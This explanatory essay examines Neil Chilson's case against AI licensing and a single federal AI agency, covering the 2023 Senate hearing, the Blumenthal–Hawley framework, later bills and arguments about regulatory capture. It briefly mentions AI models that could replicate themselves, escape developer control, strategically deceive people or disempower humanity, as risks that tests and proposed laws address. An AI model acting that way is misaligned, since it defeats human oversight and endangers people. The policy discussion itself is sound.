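# Neil Chilson's case against AI licensing and a new federal AI agency

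## The proposals to license AI developers and the case for them

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who argues against requiring a government licence to develop or release the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and against creating a single federal agency for AI. He worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, as an adviser to its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, and from July 2017 as acting chief technologist, according to the FTC's *Neil Chilson* page. He then guided technology-policy grants at Stand Together, a philanthropic network, and in 2023 held a senior research post at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *Biography* of him. He is now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, where he promotes a policy and cultural climate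 that lets emerging technologies thrive, according to *About Neil* (2025).

### What a licence is, and what it is not

People on both sides of the dispute use "licensing" loosely. Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. Under a registration rule, the company tells a public body that the model exists, files some facts about it, and goes ahead. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company does what the rules or its own promises require and reports the findings, but someone else decides what to do about them. Liability lets the company release whatever it likes but makes it pay later if a court holds it responsible for harm.

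A developer's licence is permission to be in the business, which the state grants on conditions and can refuse or revoke. Pre-approval applies to the product, so even a company in good standing must wait for officials to clear a particular model, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a drug. Both require an official's agreement before the company may act, while registration, audits and liability do not.

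People confuse these tools partly because they are easy to combine. A licence can require its holder to register every model and submit to audits, and a licensed company can still face lawsuits. Most of the proposals below combine several tools, and their sponsors did not always distinguish between them.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Congress's most prominent discussion of AI licensing took place on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to plead for regulation,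 but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) records more disagreement than his remark suggests.

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume, among other things, that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed three. First, a new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Second, models would have to meet safety standards before deployment, including passing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can replicate itself and escape its developer's control. Third, independent experts from neither the company nor the agency would audit whether a model met those standards.

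Altman had asked for less in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial capability threshold. The "or" matters because registration alone would give the government no power to stop anything. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was intended for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what models could do in 2023. He accepted that a rule such as labelling AI-generated images needed no licensing agency.

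Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold should lie. Altman replied that the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate, and suggested two offhand: the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. They did not discuss a practical difficulty with such a list, which is that a developer can estimate a model's computation before training starts but can test its capabilities only once it exists. Altman had asked for licences both to develop and to release models, but a capability threshold is better suited to release.

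Altman told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and on the few other leading companies. He did not want new rules to slow startups, independent researchers or open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify. He did not propose to exempt them from all rules, because a smaller model can still cause great harm. Altman later moved away from licensing, but in 2023 his support gave the idea much of its credibility.

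Marcus asked Kennedy for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and money for research on trustworthy AI. He thought the job probably needed a cabinet-level organisation, because the risks were many and the existing agencies would each see only some of them. He told Hirono that a developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. Unlike Altman, he would base scrutiny on the size of the audience. A company might release a system to one million or ten million people and learn from the results, but should not reach a hundred million without external review. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees, a danger Chilson's side would later stress. He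 said rules might look like action while their cost kept "the little players" out.

Some participants in the hearing disagreed. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions, rather than the underlying technology. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, though she allowed that some AI tools might need a licence. Graham, who compared developing AI to building a nuclear power plant, wanted an agency that could issue licences and take them away. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that approach, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. He proposed giving injured people a federal right to sue instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a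 Democrat, warned that companies would outmanoeuvre any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Despite his doubts, Hawley joined Blumenthal four months later in proposing a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. It was the first item in their bipartisan framework, an outline for legislation that they announced on 8 September 2023.

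The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that build "sophisticated general-purpose" models (its example is GPT-4) and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes (its example is facial recognition). The first category follows Altman's idea of regulating by capability, and the second is closer to IBM's idea of regulating by use. The outline has no numerical threshold and no exemption for small firms or open-source projects, so it would cover a startup with a modest facial-recognition product, however little computation the product needed.

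An applicant would have to register information about its models and maintain four programmes: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and the reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions concern how a company operates. The outline requires a testing programme but sets no standard that models must meet, and it does not require officials to approve each model. In the terms above, it describes a developer's licence rather than pre-approval. That reading is partly an inference, because the opening sentence requires companies only to "register" with the oversight body, and the word "licensing" first appears in the next sentence. The outline also does not specify a power to refuse or withdraw a licence, which Graham and Altman had both treated as the point of having one. Presumably a company that let its testing programme lapse would lose its licence, but a bill would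 have had to settle that.

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", a phrase that covers applicants but leaves unclear whether the body could also audit companies that already held a licence. Its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules intended to limit regulatory capture and the revolving door between regulator and industry. The outline has no detail on what the rules would contain, and whether they could achieve that purpose is disputed. The body would cooperate with other enforcers. The senators suggested only "considering" giving state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, authority to enforce the same rules alongside the federal body.

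Hawley's preferred remedy stayed in as a separate item. It would let people sue AI companies for privacy breaches, civil-rights violations and other recognisable harms, whether or not the company held a licence.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, Inside Privacy reported. The framework did not become law, and when the two senators introduced a bill on advanced AI in September 2025, they left out the licence for the time being. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

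The bill bars developers from deploying a model if they have not taken part in the programme, but it sets no standard that a model could fail, and the department only gives the developer a report. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a stronger rule, a ban on deployment until a model meets required safety criteria. An energy secretary who read "participate" broadly might delay a release until testing had finished, but a developer with a bad report could still go ahead. The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements and on whether a new agency was necessary.

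By September 2026, Senate negotiators were again seeking federal authority to block unsafe AI models. Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, found it unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

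### Why supporters want permission before release

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made a detailed case for licensing in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), published within weeks of the framework's announcement. The group argued that nobody, including the leading companies, can reliably predict what the next model will be able to do, and that some existing skills were already alarming, including scaling up targeted phishing and helping non-experts cause a pandemic. A company acting in good faith can learn what its model is able to do only after training it, or even after releasing it, when people who mean harm may discover the same abilities.

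Finding a problem after release is tolerable for most products, because the maker can recall them. OpenAI could likewise withdraw GPT-4, because it kept the model's weights within its own and Microsoft's systems. But once weights are public, anyone can copy them, and a recall order can't reach every copy. By 2023 a Meta model had already leaked online, and Hawley and Blumenthal had written to the company about it. Withdrawing a model also can't undo some harms, such as a pandemic it helped start. This is a strong argument for a check before release, but it applies to only some of the worries the senators listed in May 2023. Though bad medical advice and faked election notices are serious, a company can correct a hosted model that produces them, and courts can award damages.

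The Center for AI Policy wanted both licensing and extensive liability. It proposed an explicit duty of care for developers of advanced AI, and joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from the developer when the person who misused the model has no money. For damage above $100 million, it wanted strict liability, under which the victim need not prove negligence, because it thought any specific standard of careful conduct would be out of date within a few years. These rules give developers a financial reason to be careful, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of liability for a disaster ten times larger than its assets deters it no more than the threat of liability for one that would just bankrupt it. After the worst outcomes on the group's list, which included human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Supporters of licensing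 therefore think these risks require a check beforehand.

Supporters of licensing also argue that developers know things about their models that others do not. OpenAI tested and adjusted GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and Marcus complained at the hearing that outsiders still had no idea what data had gone into it. A licence application would give officials such facts while they could still act on them. Compulsory disclosure would provide the same facts, but officials would need a licensing system to refuse permission after reading them.

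Under the Center for AI Policy's proposal, officials would review a model's technical safeguards and their known limits, the developer's protection against theft or leaks, and test results on abilities such as writing malware, designing bioweapons, replicating without human help and deceiving people strategically. A fast-track form would let through systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection or demand forecasting. Thresholds would account for how effectively a model uses computation, so that dangerous models would not fall below them as training methods became more efficient. This goes well beyond the framework, which would have checked only that a company had a testing programme. The argument from irreversible harm requires the stronger version, because a company with exemplary procedures can still release a dangerous model.

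The strength of the case depends on evidence that was thin in 2023. The group expected that runaway AI progress could pose catastrophic risks within three to ten years, a period that began only in late 2026, and it relied more on early demonstrations and expert warnings than on any record of damage. Supporters can fairly answer that waiting for such a record defeats the purpose, but they still need officials who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one before anything has gone wrong.

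The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University raised the same problem, though it was sympathetic to licensing. Its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency or organisation "to license AI software". In its response to the framework, CSET said that before the government can license firms properly, it has to define the elements of safety, responsibility and harm that the firms must address. It offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of past failures, as a starting point. That is sensible for harms that have already occurred, but the catastrophes that best justify a licence have not, so the database gives a licensing body little help in writing tests for them.

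## Chilson's argument against a single AI agency

Chilson first responded to the May 2023 hearing with satire. Within a day, he had posted a short essay in the style of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* on his newsletter, *Out of Control*. It called for a federal agency to regulate all intelligence. He explained the idea the day after the hearing on the *Federalist Radio Hour* (2023), a conservative podcast. He said that if Congress was going to regulate artificial intelligence, it should not discriminate against natural intelligence, which had created AI and had brought the world to the brink of disaster many times. He wrote the essay with ChatGPT's help and called the agency OASIS, an acronym he took from people at OpenAI who wanted a real agency.

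The joke is a reductio ad absurdum, because one agency obviously could not oversee all intelligence and all its effects. Chilson said AI includes diagnostic software, self-driving cars, image generators and the predictive text on a phone, so an agency for AI and all its effects would probably be too broad as well.

This argument works against a loosely defined AI agency. Predictive text and self-driving cars share some methods but hardly any risks, so a law that simply required officials to regulate "AI" would give them little idea what to cover. The argument works less well against Altman's proposal, because predictive text would fall well below his capability threshold. Chilson conceded on the podcast that he was unsure what Altman meant to cover and that the proposal might be more nuanced than it had sounded.

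The comparison with people also leaves out two concerns of licensing supporters. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, whereas a surgeon's skill stays with the surgeon, and each new model may have abilities that no earlier one had. Still, governments license some uses of human intelligence, such as surgery, through separate bodies with expertise in the field, which is close to what Chilson wants for AI.

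### The expertise argument

Chilson and Adam Thierer made the serious version of the case soon afterwards in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023). They start from the theory that Congress delegates to agencies to get specialised knowledge. If the knowledge is easy to come by, an agency has no advantage over Congress. If a set of problems calls for several unrelated kinds of knowledge, giving them all to one body is inefficient, particularly when other agencies already have the knowledge. Anyone who proposes a new agency therefore has to identify a need for expertise that no existing body meets.

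Chilson and Thierer think an AI agency fails this test because AI is a general-purpose technology. They accept that its uses share a core of technical knowledge, and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. But deciding whether and how to regulate a use takes knowledge of that use. For example, an engineer can measure how many tumours a program misses in chest scans. Whether that number is acceptable depends on how many a radiologist would miss and how much a late diagnosis harms the patient, and the FDA already has people who deal with such questions. The engineer's measurements would not help decide how much risk a bank or a police force should take.

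An agency with authority over every use of AI would have to acquire the knowledge of dozens of other agencies, or overrule those agencies without it. Chilson and Thierer call such a body a "shadow legislator", because it would replace Congress and parts of those other agencies. It would also lack the specialisation that was the reason for creating an agency in the first place.

They also argue from history that the United States has never had a regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics. It has relied on common law, consumer protection, competition and rules for particular applications, and several agencies, including the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, can already take unsafe products off the market. Chilson held this view before AI was the issue. The Senate Rules Committee's list of his publications includes a 2019 *Washington Post* article against a federal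 agency for Big Tech, and he and Thierer wrote in 2023 that the earlier analysis also applied to an AI regulator. Their other main objection, regulatory capture, does not depend on this argument.

The expertise argument is strong against an agency for all of AI, but breadth can't be the only problem with such an agency. The FTC, which Chilson holds up as a model, polices most of the American economy under a very general statute. It is limited because it asks much the same questions of everyone, namely whether their conduct injured consumers and whether it harmed competition. An AI agency with an equally narrow question might avoid this objection.

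The line between technical and policy expertise is also less clear than Chilson and Thierer's argument requires. An FDA reviewer who cannot tell whether a model's test results are reliable cannot make up for that with medical knowledge. Their concession about pooling technical knowledge supports a shared body that advises the other agencies, but not one that makes rules for the whole economy. Carpenter (2024), writing on FDA-style approval for AI, allowed that critics such as Chilson and Thierer "may have it right", but thought people should first work out what such a regime would entail.

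### What Chilson would do instead

Under Chilson's alternative, officials would start with a particular use of AI and ask whom it affects, what good it does and what could go wrong. They would then ask whether customers, reputation and private codes of conduct already restrain companies, and whether an existing law or agency covers the remaining risks. If a serious risk remained, they would first consider strengthening the agency that knows the industry.

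In 2023 Chilson's argument left room for a good deal of regulation. He said on the podcast that there was a better case for rules like those that already govern cars and drugs when AI is used in cars or medical devices, where a failure can kill, although he suspected that the existing rules were too risk-averse. He could accept requiring a company to get FDA clearance for a diagnostic program, but he objected to requiring a developer to get clearance for the underlying general model regardless of its use.

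For AI uses without an obvious specialist regulator, Chilson pointed to the FTC's work on privacy. He argued that the FTC became the main US privacy regulator by enforcing its general statute case by case. If a company promises to keep customers' data private and then sells it, the FTC can act against the deception without first writing a rule about data sales. In his view, a ban on deceiving people lasts longer than detailed industry rules, which quickly go out of date. Under the same approach, the FTC could act against a company that made false promises about how its chatbot worked.

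Chilson acknowledged weaknesses in the existing agencies his plan relies on. He thought the FTC had become more political and had a poor recent record of focusing on real injuries to consumers. Asked, in effect, whether government could keep up, he said that the agencies that police fraud and election lies were perhaps not effective, but that this was separate from the AI question. The two issues are hard to separate, because his plan can work only as well as the existing agencies do. Case-by-case enforcement also tends to begin after someone has been harmed. Chilson accepts this, and he described Americans as pioneers who deal with problems as they come up. That does not answer supporters of licensing, who worry most about irreversible harm.

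Three years later, Chilson (2026) applied the same principle to legislation in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*. He defended the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a March 2026 outline for Congress that he likened to the term sheet that opens a business negotiation. The framework would override some state laws aimed at AI but keep laws that apply to everyone, including tort law, under which injured people sue. Chilson objected that the new state laws make developers answer for harm that other people do with their models, and so redirect enforcement "away from bad actors and toward deep pockets".

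In the article, Chilson does not discuss a new agency, and he prefers general law, as he did in 2023. But he now also argues that model development needs a consistent national standard because it is inherently interstate, since a company trains a model in one state and deploys it in all of them. In 2023 he had advised people to stop talking about AI in general and look for solutions use by use. The two positions are compatible if the national standard mostly leaves developers alone. If it imposes any duties on them, some federal body has to administer those duties.

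Chilson testified before a House subcommittee on 30 June 2026, at a hearing mostly about subjects other than an AI agency. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026) page lists ten bills, on subjects from robotics to memory chips, and none of their titles mentions an AI agency. One was a draft Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology Experts Urge Congress to Secure U.S. Dominance in Technology* (2026), Chilson told members that Chinese developers had got ahead in open-source AI partly because they could not keep up with American frontier models. He added that the good American models are closed and that startups and the public cannot easily access them. This testimony is only indirectly relevant to the agency question, through his and Thierer's 2023 prediction that an AI agency would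 favour the leading companies and constrain open-source models.

### Wheeler's regulator without licences

Like Chilson, Tom Wheeler opposed AI licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), but he still wanted an agency. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and in Wheeler's experience they came to protect the businesses that held them more than the public. He also thought that licensing only the most powerful models would miss the open-source ones, as radio licensing misses pirate stations, which can consist of just a laptop and a cheap transmitter.

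Wheeler agreed with Chilson that AI needs no new laws against fraud or discrimination, which are illegal whatever tool people use. But he thought industrial-age statutes and agencies were too often inadequate for AI's less familiar effects. He wanted a new federal agency with expertise in AI development and use. It would bring together companies, government and civil society to write standards, and enforce them against every provider, large or small.

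Wheeler's favourite illustration was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy. Because the toy gave off a weak radio signal, it had to meet FCC standards, which limit interference with other users of the airwaves but leave the design to the maker. He wanted AI standards that likewise govern effects.

The example partly supports Chilson's argument. The FCC could regulate Elmo without knowing anything about toys because it was concerned only with radio interference, a physical effect that is the same for a toy and a television. Wheeler's AI agency would set standards for effects on "individuals and society", which covers nearly everything, so Chilson and Thierer's objection to a shadow legislator applies to it almost unchanged. A narrower agency would do better, but it would need an equivalent of radio interference, some dangerous property that a model has regardless of the industry in which people use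 it.

### Dangers that come with the model

Supporters of regulating models think models have several such properties. A model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software has that ability whether its user works for a hospital or a criminal gang. The hospital's regulator can demand better defences but has no authority over the model. Prosecutors can pursue the attacker only if they can identify them and the attacker lives within their jurisdiction. Often the developer is the only party the law can reach who could have prevented the attack.

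Loss of control is an even harder case, because it can happen without anyone intending harm. GovAI's *Why We Need a New Agency to Regulate Advanced Artificial Intelligence* bases its case for an agency on the risk that AI may surpass human intelligence and that people may then be unable to keep meaningful control of it. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied similar reasoning to model releases. He wrote that release should be "blocked or reversed" if models did not meet high safety standards, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

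On the podcast in 2023, Chilson set existential harms aside, though he said he was not dismissing them and that people should think about them. His argument dealt with other harms, most of which he regarded as relabeled worries about social media. Cybersecurity was an exception, because he worried that generative models would let criminals write huge numbers of convincing phishing emails tailored to each victim. He expected the safety layer that companies put on top of their models to catch much of this, and he expected people to adapt, but only after a period in which criminals had the advantage.

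That safety layer is a control on the model. Chilson was content for developers to use one but did not want a licensing body to require it. The layer also does little for open models, because users can run them without it. Open-source developers are among the people he most wants to protect from regulation.

Chilson addressed existential risk from AI in *Reason*'s *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Chilson objects that this builds their conclusion into the definition, because a system can predict without steering, as Google Maps does when it forecasts a commute but cannot clear the traffic. He argues that language models only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans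 are conventional software that people design and can inspect. He adds that even a superintelligent system would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that would resist it and that no amount of computing power can fully predict.

The point about definitions is fair. The description of agents was already out of date when the review appeared, because developers were training the models themselves to plan and to use tools over many steps. Such an agent's plan comes largely from the trained network, which nobody can read like ordinary code. The argument about complex systems gives a reason to doubt the book's claim that disaster is certain. But a supporter of safety checks needs only a modest probability of disaster, and the review does not show that the probability is low. Chilson ends by asking for governance of "real risks", and the first two he names are cybersecurity and misuse,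 where the case for examining models is easiest to make.

His position shifted during 2026. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), a post on his newsletter, still treats models as general-purpose tools with "some dangerous uses". But in it he supports voluntary testing and says it is reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful new tools. A head start for defenders makes sense only if the model itself has a dangerous ability before anyone has put it to a particular use.

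Chilson and Thierer (2026) wrote *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* on 14 June, two days after the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, a step they condemned as arbitrary. They called on Congress to pass a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and transparent procedures, under civilian authorities. This request for a law about a class of models went further than their 2023 position, which was that officials should assess each application separately.

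Chilson and Thierer repeated their opposition to FDA-style licensing in the same post, and the framework they describe does not require a new agency, since an existing body such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could run it. But the framework does narrow the 2023 argument. Judging whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack takes scarce technical knowledge, and the answer matters to every industry. By Chilson and Thierer's own test, that is a good reason to give the job to one body.

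### The Sanders–Casar department

The boldest current proposal for an AI agency is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until the department had set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Superintelligence would remain illegal, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

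Chilson's 2023 argument applies only partly to the department, because its approval power would cover advanced systems and not every product that contains AI. How far the argument applies depends on the definitions. According to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second category is narrow, but the first could plausibly include general-purpose models that companies already sell. A department that decided which of those models were lawful would decide what tools every industry could have, which would make it very close to the economy-wide regulator Chilson warned about.

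Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to the open-ended pause and to a cabinet-level department controlling the technology. They also said the bill contradicted Sanders's earlier plans to fund public programmes from AI companies' returns, since a pause would shrink those returns. Some current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

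## The argument that licensing protects large companies

Chilson and Thierer's other objection to an AI agency is that it would come to serve the companies it regulated. Narrowing the agency's responsibilities would weaken their argument about expertise but strengthen this one. An office responsible for every use of AI would hear from hospitals, banks and carmakers with conflicting interests, while an office that licensed only frontier models would deal mostly with a few developers.

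### How capture would work

In their R Street Institute essay, Chilson and Thierer argue that all agencies tend towards capture, and that agencies writing rules for a single industry run the highest risk. When officials write the first rules, they need help from people who understand the technology. Many of those people work for the leading companies, which gain if the rules raise their rivals' costs. Later, both the agency and the industry come to want to avoid disruption, because a new kind of product could take customers from the established companies and make the agency's rules obsolete. Chilson and Thierer think the public could end up worse off than with no AI agency.

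A licence adds to the danger because it lets the agency decide who may compete. On the Federalist Radio Hour, Chilson called licensing "a pit of cronyism waiting to happen". He found the senators' interest in it strange because Congress had long worried about large technology companies raising barriers to entry, and he thought the best barrier was a law against competing without a certificate. He said that anybody with a computer and a good graphics processor could build a model at the time. He expected licensing to leave only the large companies that could afford to comply.

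Chilson argued that licensing regimes have usually protected the leading companies, whatever their sponsors intended. He said that Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI, had used regulation against rivals in the past, but that he did not know whether Altman had the same aim. He also noted that OpenAI's charter had always envisioned cooperating with government. His argument depends on who pays for a licensing regime and who writes its rules, not on whether Altman is sincere.

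### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, holding a licence costs every developer $20 million a year in testing, staff and legal work. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 50% for a company with $40 million, which would probably close or sell itself to a larger one. This would happen even if every official were honest and no large company had lobbied.

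The obvious fix is to exempt companies with revenue below, say, $500 million. The small company would then pay nothing, which answers most of what Chilson said on the podcast about newcomers. But a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would face a new $20 million bill. That is 4% of its revenue, twenty times the share that the $10 billion company pays. If it makes ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales, its revenue would have to reach about $700 million before it earned as much as it did just below the threshold. Some owners would keep their companies small or sell them instead. Congress could phase the cost in as revenue grows, but a thorough test of a model costs about the same regardless of who built it, so the government would have to pay the difference or accept weaker tests for smaller companies.

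A revenue threshold is also poorly suited to the safety case for licensing. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a very dangerous model and remain exempt. A threshold based on computation would cover that start-up, but it would apply whether or not a company could afford to comply.

Licensing creates a different problem for small companies that build on other people's models. If a large developer publishes its model's weights, hundreds of exempt companies can adapt the model without paying to train their own. But a licence might require the developer to report dangerous incidents. Khan (2026), criticising a later OpenAI proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a developer can no longer see how people use its model once the weights are public. If officials enforced the reporting requirement strictly, the developer would stop publishing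 weights, and the exempt companies would have to buy access from a licence holder.

The exemption would also let companies above the threshold shape the rules that a growing rival must later meet. They have a strong reason to lobby, while companies below the threshold have little reason to pay lobbyists to argue about requirements that don't yet apply to them.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

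Chilson does not appear to have published a response to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023, so what follows applies his argument to it and may not match his own view. The argument is easy to make against the framework, which had no exemption for small companies. A facial-recognition start-up would have needed the same four compliance programmes as OpenAI.

Industry also had some part in the drafting. In *A new framework for regulating AI*, an email to supporters sent six days after the announcement, Blumenthal (2023) wrote that senators had called on "top industry executives and leading experts" to help shape legislation. At a hearing that month, he said his conversations with industry leaders had encouraged him, according to the U.S. Senate record. This is weak evidence of capture, because legislators have to talk to the companies they plan to regulate, and the experts these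 senators had heard from included critics such as Marcus.

The framework's stated protection against capture is a set of conflict-of-interest rules. These can stop an official from holding shares in a licensed company, or from approving its application and joining it a month later. They don't reduce the fixed cost of compliance, and they offer little help to an honest official who must rely on the companies to explain what is technically possible. Rules that are too strict may increase that reliance by keeping industry experts out of the agency. Khan argues that a credible testing body has to hire people from frontier developers because the expertise barely exists anywhere else. She therefore wants cooling-off periods and rules that bar officials from decisions about former employers.

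Other parts of the outline from Senator Blumenthal's office might do more to limit capture. It proposes a public database of models and serious incidents, and it would give independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate a model. Outsiders could use both to challenge a licensing body that had become too friendly with its licence holders. Private lawsuits would also let injured people act when the body would not. But these measures would not reduce the facial-recognition start-up's costs, and the threat of lawsuits would probably add to them.

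### What the evidence covers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of regulatory capture in US AI policy. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They asked what the public-interest goals of regulation were and what companies wanted, then showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

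Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy. When they described what capture might produce, most worried about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said AI companies had no market to protect because they had not yet commercialised their products, which they have since done. The other said regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs".

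The interviews give Chilson's argument some support. A former congressional staffer said that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. The interviewees also cast doubt on conflict-of-interest rules as the main defence against corporate influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and a company can do it without offering any official a job or a gift.

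But agenda-setting can also favour the policy Chilson prefers. Three interviewees said companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of direct regulation of general-purpose models, which is close to what he and Thierer recommended in 2023. The recommendation may still be right, but industry influence could lead to it as easily as to a licensing regime. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* associates OpenAI with regulatory capture because of the company's efforts to avoid or soften rules. It also notes that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent millions on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025.

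The study cannot show whether licensing would keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues used a small, non-random sample and asked what companies were doing when no US regime for general-purpose AI was in force, whereas Chilson was predicting the effects of one. The remark about billion-dollar training runs is still a serious problem for his argument, because $20 million is only 2% of $1 billion. If a licence covers only models that cost that much to train, the need for capital keeps out far more competitors than the licence does.

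Training costs fall, however, so a threshold set at a fixed capability would gradually cover cheaper models. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made this point in June 2023 in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train. A $20 million licence would be the main expense for such a model. Officials could keep raising the threshold as the best models improve, but they would then stop checking models whose abilities had once worried them enough to require a licence.

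Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Chilson that licensing would favour incumbents, and they wrote that the lobbying for it "can be seen as regulatory capture". They were more concerned about a few companies supplying everyone. If thousands of applications use one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them, and employers who use it to screen job applicants may all reject the same person. They also argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. Such a law could still protect incumbents, because start-ups that need investors and customers would obey it.

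Chilson addressed competition again in April 2025, in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) argued that overregulation was the biggest threat to a competitive market. He cited George Stigler, the economist who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep competitors out. As evidence of competition, he said that 11 developers had built models at GPT-4's level in 2024 and cited an industry map of 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the previous year's edition.

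These figures show that many companies entered the market when the United States had no licensing regime, but not how many such a regime would have kept out. Chilson gave no estimate of what compliance would cost a small developer. Many companies on the map make tools or applications, so a licence for frontier models might not apply to them. The number of developers at GPT-4's level also slightly weakens his argument, because an agency that dealt with 11 competitors would be harder to capture than one that dealt with two or three.

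Chilson was more persuasive about open models. He said they give small companies advanced technology without the cost of developing it, so companies compete more on how well they adapt a model to a particular job. A rule that discouraged open releases could therefore hurt companies it did not cover.

Chilson's own proposals are also open to capture by large companies. He asked Congress for safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal risk if they followed minimal compliance practices. Somebody would have to decide which practices qualified, and the largest developers would have the same reason to influence that decision as they would to influence licence conditions. He also wanted to limit developers' liability when other people misuse their models. He presented this as help for start-ups, but it would also help OpenAI and Google.

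### Whether capture is a reason to have no regulator

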